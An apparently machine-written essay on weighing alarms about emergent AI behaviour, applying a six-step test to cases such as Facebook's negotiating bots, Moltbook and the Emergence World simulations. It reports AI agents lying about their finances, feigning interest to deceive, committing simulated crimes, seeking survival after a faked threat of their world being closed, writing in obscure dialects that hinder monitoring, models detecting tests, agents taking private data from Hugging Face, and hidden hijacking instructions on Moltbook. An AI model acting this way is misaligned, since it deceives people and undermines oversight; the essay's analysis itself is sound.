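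Forecasters can abuse the direction of an allowance for surprise as easily as its size. Lifland and Halstead both assume that unknown problems will delay AI, which is reasonable for people whose last scenario predicted progress that was too fast. An expert who had predicted 14 per cent on the programming benchmark should probably adjust towards faster progress. Forecasters who base the allowance on their own past errors cannot choose whichever direction suits their argument. They should also apply it only once, at the end, because five people who each double an estimate to be safe multiply it by 32.

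An allowance for surprise should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. A prediction that something unforeseen will happen is too vague for that, but a company can test its estimate that each incident has a 5 per cent chance of being a new type. If that estimate were right, there would be only a 0.6 per cent chance that the next 100 incidents would all be of familiar types, so if they were, the company should lower its estimate. If 20 of them were new, it should raise the estimate and find out what had changed.

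## When is alarm about emergent behaviour exaggerated, and when is calm?

A company that correctly estimates how often its AI system will surprise it still has to decide which surprises are dangerous. Someone who claims that an unexpected event shows a dangerous new development in AI has to establish six things:

1. The event happened as reported.
2. Nobody prompted or staged it.
3. The behaviour was new relative to the system's training.
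4. It would recur outside the test or demonstration.
5. It could lead to harm by some path that people can describe.
6. Existing safeguards would not stop it.

Suppose a reader thinks each step has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all six hold is then only 12 per cent, so the reader should doubt any single alarm. But if people raise 20 unrelated alarms in a year, each with the same 12 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 92 per cent.

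An alarm's failure at one step is also little evidence that the system is safe. The third step, for example, matters only to claims that an AI system has developed something by itself. A model that repeats a recipe for poison from its training data has not done so, but someone could still die as a result.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to divide a few books, hats and balls between themselves. The bots first learnt to imitate negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the value of the items they obtained. When both bots learnt at the same time, their messages drifted away from English. One bot kept repeating "to me", perhaps as a way of counting items.

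The bots' messages had become garbled, and the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learnt. This small change to the training prevented the drift from English. News stories soon claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented their own language, but there was no panic. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the reward had given the bots no reason to stick to English. This kind of drift was therefore predictable, and nobody described how it could hurt anyone.

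The same paper reports that some bots acted as if they wanted an item that was worthless to them, then presented giving it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and it would work on customers as well as on other bots. The result deserved more attention, but anyone who stopped reading after learning that the secret language was a myth would have missed it.

### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

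In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted by itself to Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting.

The claim fails at the third step, because the model, PaLM, had been trained on Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali among its training languages. Bengali made up only about 0.03 per cent of the training data, but the total was 780 billion tokens, so PaLM had seen roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali, the length of several hundred books.

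Google then defended the narrower claim that nobody had trained PaLM to translate, but its publicity was wrong about the training data. Later that year, three Google researchers, Briakou, Cherry and Foster, found that PaLM's training text happened to include more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, across at least 44 languages. The model may still have generalised well beyond those examples.

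### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and started to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz later found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The paper also reports that the news site 404 Media showed a person could post as any agent, because the site had left its database open, and that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

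Li then tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, scores about 1.3.

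Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first accounts to post about six things that had gone viral, and none was clearly autonomous. Four of the six began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

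These percentages are rough. An agent that posts only when it finds something interesting will look human by this measure, and a manifesto that a person writes into an agent's instructions will look like the agent's own work if the agent publishes it on schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. Li did have one good check, a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 88 per cent were irregular, compared with 37 per cent overall.

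People certainly did not type every post. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, although the study did not verify that its accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

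Ideas also spread less on Moltbook than they seemed to. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched the network for messages that told agents to pass them on, and found clusters of posts that looked like a spreading infection. But one or a few agents had written most of the posts in each cluster, and the message soon disappeared when those agents stopped posting.

The alarm about conscious, hostile agents therefore fails mainly at the second step. Moltbook was still unsafe in two ways that did not depend on agents developing anything new. Its open database let strangers take over other people's agents, and Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory study which found that 2.6 per cent of the content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read it.

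### Crime in Emergence World

The Emergence World simulations had much better records. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on laws, and died if their energy ran out.

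| Town | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arsons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within about a week | few |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

The totals for Gemini and Grok come from SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news report, divides Grok's 183 crimes into 106 physical attacks, 71 thefts and six arsons.

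Some retellings changed the results. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, counts the collapse as a harm to communities "even if virtual". It also claims that the Gemini agents kept order, although they committed more crimes than all the other agents together. (The OECD adds that the monitor does not represent its official views.)

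The main problem is at the second step. Emergence AI, the company that ran the simulation, gave the agents tools for punching, stealing and arson. It told them that these acts were crimes, but its instructions were ambiguous. Agents needed "influence" and could gain it by asserting "social dominance". The company listed punching as an example of this, then called violence criminal in the next sentence. In the description of the arson tool, it told agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

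Some agents' roles pushed them further. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary, and the "intel specialist" was supposed to take what it could. The first fight that Akkil and colleagues describe in the Grok town was between these two. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time may have mattered in the Gemini town, where crime kept rising, but the Grok agents punched each other within hours.

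The staging does not fully explain the crimes, because all five towns had the same tools and roles, yet the Claude agents committed none. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that agents turn to crime spontaneously, but reasonable evidence that these models respond differently to the same opportunities for crime. The strength of that evidence depends on repetition. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times with similar overall results, but they report figures for only one run of each. Ten agents who retaliate against one another are also not ten independent tests.

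Emergence AI's more worrying claim was that well-behaved agents can pick up bad habits from others. Verdict, a business news site, reported that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. There were three such offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent against an arsonist who had burnt down its home twice. They amount to one episode, which looks more like retaliation than a loss of values.

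The effect on Grok was much larger and in the opposite direction. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when grouped only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. If an agent's companions affect its behaviour, as they did in the naming game, they can evidently improve it as well as worsen it.

Readers could also have taken too much comfort from these results. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest in the headline. But when Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with their bank balances, the Claude town had the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while claiming to have none. The next highest count of such lies was seven. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they starved.

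The newsletter aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, praises the open records but lists the designed incentives, the small population and the role of chance as limitations. Another newsletter, reamby, objects in *The World that deleted itself* that the simulated setting itself shapes what agents do. According to Avaz, Emergence AI co-founder Satya Nitta agrees that the results are not a direct forecast of the real world.

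The company also has a commercial interest in the remedy it recommends. Nitta told Verdict that no safeguards inside the models will be enough, and that agents need a separate layer of software that checks actions by mathematical proof. Emergence AI advertises much the same thing on its website, in *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*. The recommendation may well be right, since an agent cannot burn down a building if the software blocks the command. But the five towns differed only in their models, so the experiment did not test such a layer.

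### The "secret" language

In September the company released Emergence World 2, with seven towns and newer models. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that this time the researchers deliberately introduced phishing attacks and false information, and that agents believed false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian report, mentions a false announcement that lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. The agents then looked for ways to survive. This result is also staged, because the agents were reacting to a threat that the researchers had invented.

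But nobody had asked the agents to develop a dialect. One agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which meant that three independent reviewers had checked and improved the paper, according to the Czech public television report *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* (ČT24). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that another phrase, "the ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times as a warning that the town recorded everything.

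Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) has an overstated title, since the researchers worked out what some of the phrases meant. "Secret" also implies that the agents meant to hide something. Nitta agrees, and Actualno quotes him as seeing clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent. The linguist Niall Curry suggested to reporters that the agents may have been saving effort. His explanation fits the GPT-5.5 agents, which shortened their messages and dropped grammar, but not the Gemini agents, which became wordier.

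An experiment could help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could tell some groups of agents that people are reading their messages and tell others that nobody is. If the obscure writing serves to hide something, the groups told that they have readers should write more obscurely. If it only saves effort, what the groups are told should make little difference.

Whatever the motive, this alarm is better founded than the one in 2017. Companies monitor agents by reading their messages, so a dialect that slows down the reader weakens a safeguard. Such language has also appeared outside the simulation. ČT24 notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes wrote plain English and sometimes strings of abbreviations that people could hardly decipher. SmarterArticles rejects most of the conclusions drawn from the dialect but accepts Nitta's point that being able to observe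 agents is different from understanding them.

### The cases compared

The Hugging Face incident is the only one of these cases in which the agents harmed an outside company. It passes most of the steps:

| Alarm | Happened as reported? | Unprompted? | New relative to training? | Recurs outside the test? | Path to harm? | Gets past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots invented a language (2017) | Partly, there was no panic | Yes | Yes | Likely under a similar reward | None shown | No, a change to training prevented it |
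| A Google model taught itself Bengali (2023) | No | No | No | Yes, as ordinary translation | None shown | Not tested |
| Moltbook's agents turned against humanity (2026) | Partly, some posts were fake | Mostly not | Doubtful | Unknown | None shown for the manifestos | Not tested |
| Emergence World agents turned to crime (May 2026) | Yes, with errors in retelling | No, the tools and roles invited it | Doubtful | Unknown | Only by analogy | Not tested |
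| Emergence World agents hid their meaning (September 2026) | Partly, the motive is unclear | Yes | Unclear | Apparently | Yes, by hindering oversight | Partly |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly, cheating was familiar | It had already left the test | Yes, they took private data | Yes, but the test had weakened safeguards |

The safeguards had been weakened, so the attack does not prove that a customer's agent would do the same. But a laboratory's internal tests can have real consequences, as this one did for Hugging Face.

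### Which step do the experts dispute?

Experts who have seen the same incidents disagree about how alarmed to be, mostly because they disagree about the last three steps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They accept that models misbehave but doubt that this will lead to catastrophe, because a model can do great damage only if people give it power, and organisations are slow to hand over control where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect ordinary precautions to work, such as giving software no more access than it needs, even if nobody can guarantee that a model is aligned with human interests.

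Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much less confident about safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". If so, new abilities may arrive faster than companies can control them. The news agency ANI reports that he proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Slowing the whole industry would also slow Anthropic's competitors, but that doesn't show whether he is wrong.

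The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, is most useful for the fourth step. It warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards. This possible gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour outside them weakens the case for calm, just as it weakens the alarm about Emergence World. The report also finds that current systems are not capable enough to escape human control altogether, and that experts disagree widely about whether later ones will.

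The Hugging Face incident, which happened after both *AI as Normal Technology* and the safety report appeared, offers support to each side. Stricter isolation and quicker attention to the agents' messages might well have prevented the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary precautions of this kind. But one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to take them, which supports Amodei's worry. The dispute is therefore partly about how companies behave, so studying the models more closely will not settle it.

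### When is precaution worth its cost?

Some people answer that we should not wait for all six steps if the harm could be severe and irreversible. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $20 million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a fault that would do $50 billion of permanent damage, and the tests have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. On average, the tests would prevent 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 billion, or $400 million, of damage. They would still cover their cost if the chance of a fault were one in 2,000.

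If the developer could instead withdraw the faulty model and repair everything for $500 million, the tests would save only $4 million on average. It would then be cheaper to release the model and deal with problems as they arise. Delay has a further advantage when the damage could be permanent, because the developer can still release the model later but could not undo the damage.

This argument is sound, but it depends on how well the precaution works as well as on how bad the harm would be. If the tests caught only one fault in 100, they would cost $20 million and prevent $5 million of damage. People who call vaguely for caution don't say what it would achieve.

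Precautions have risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. Delaying a model that would have helped to find a cure does irreversible harm, because people die who could have been saved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining advanced AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' security. They prefer measures that help under many different assumptions, such as better defences against hacking.

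The size of an imagined disaster can't make up for a lack of evidence about its probability. If it could, anyone could win the argument by describing a worse one. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks whose rate we can estimate, such as car accidents, from speculative risks, where the true risk might be zero. For speculative risks, they put more weight on research that reduces the uncertainty.

High stakes can justify acting while the last three steps are still uncertain, because finding out whether a dangerous behaviour recurs may mean waiting until it does. But they do not justify acting on an alarm that fails the first step, such as one based only on a fake screenshot of a murderous agent.

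### What public concern can tell us

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults and found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Another 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

These figures do not seem to measure how dangerous AI is. Concern jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous, and then stayed almost level for two years while the models became far more capable. It also varies greatly between countries that use much the same models. Pew found in 2025 that about half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans.

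About half of the Americans in the June survey expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. These worries may be justified, but they aren't about unforeseen behaviour in the models.

News coverage probably affects public concern as well, but the amount of coverage doesn't reliably show how much new evidence there is. CoverageBook's *Emergence coverage* lists 47 pieces about the first Emergence World and 42 about the second. Someone who read ten of them would have read about the same simulated arsonists ten times. Similarly, if public concern fell next year because newspapers had lost interest, that would not be evidence that AI had become safer.
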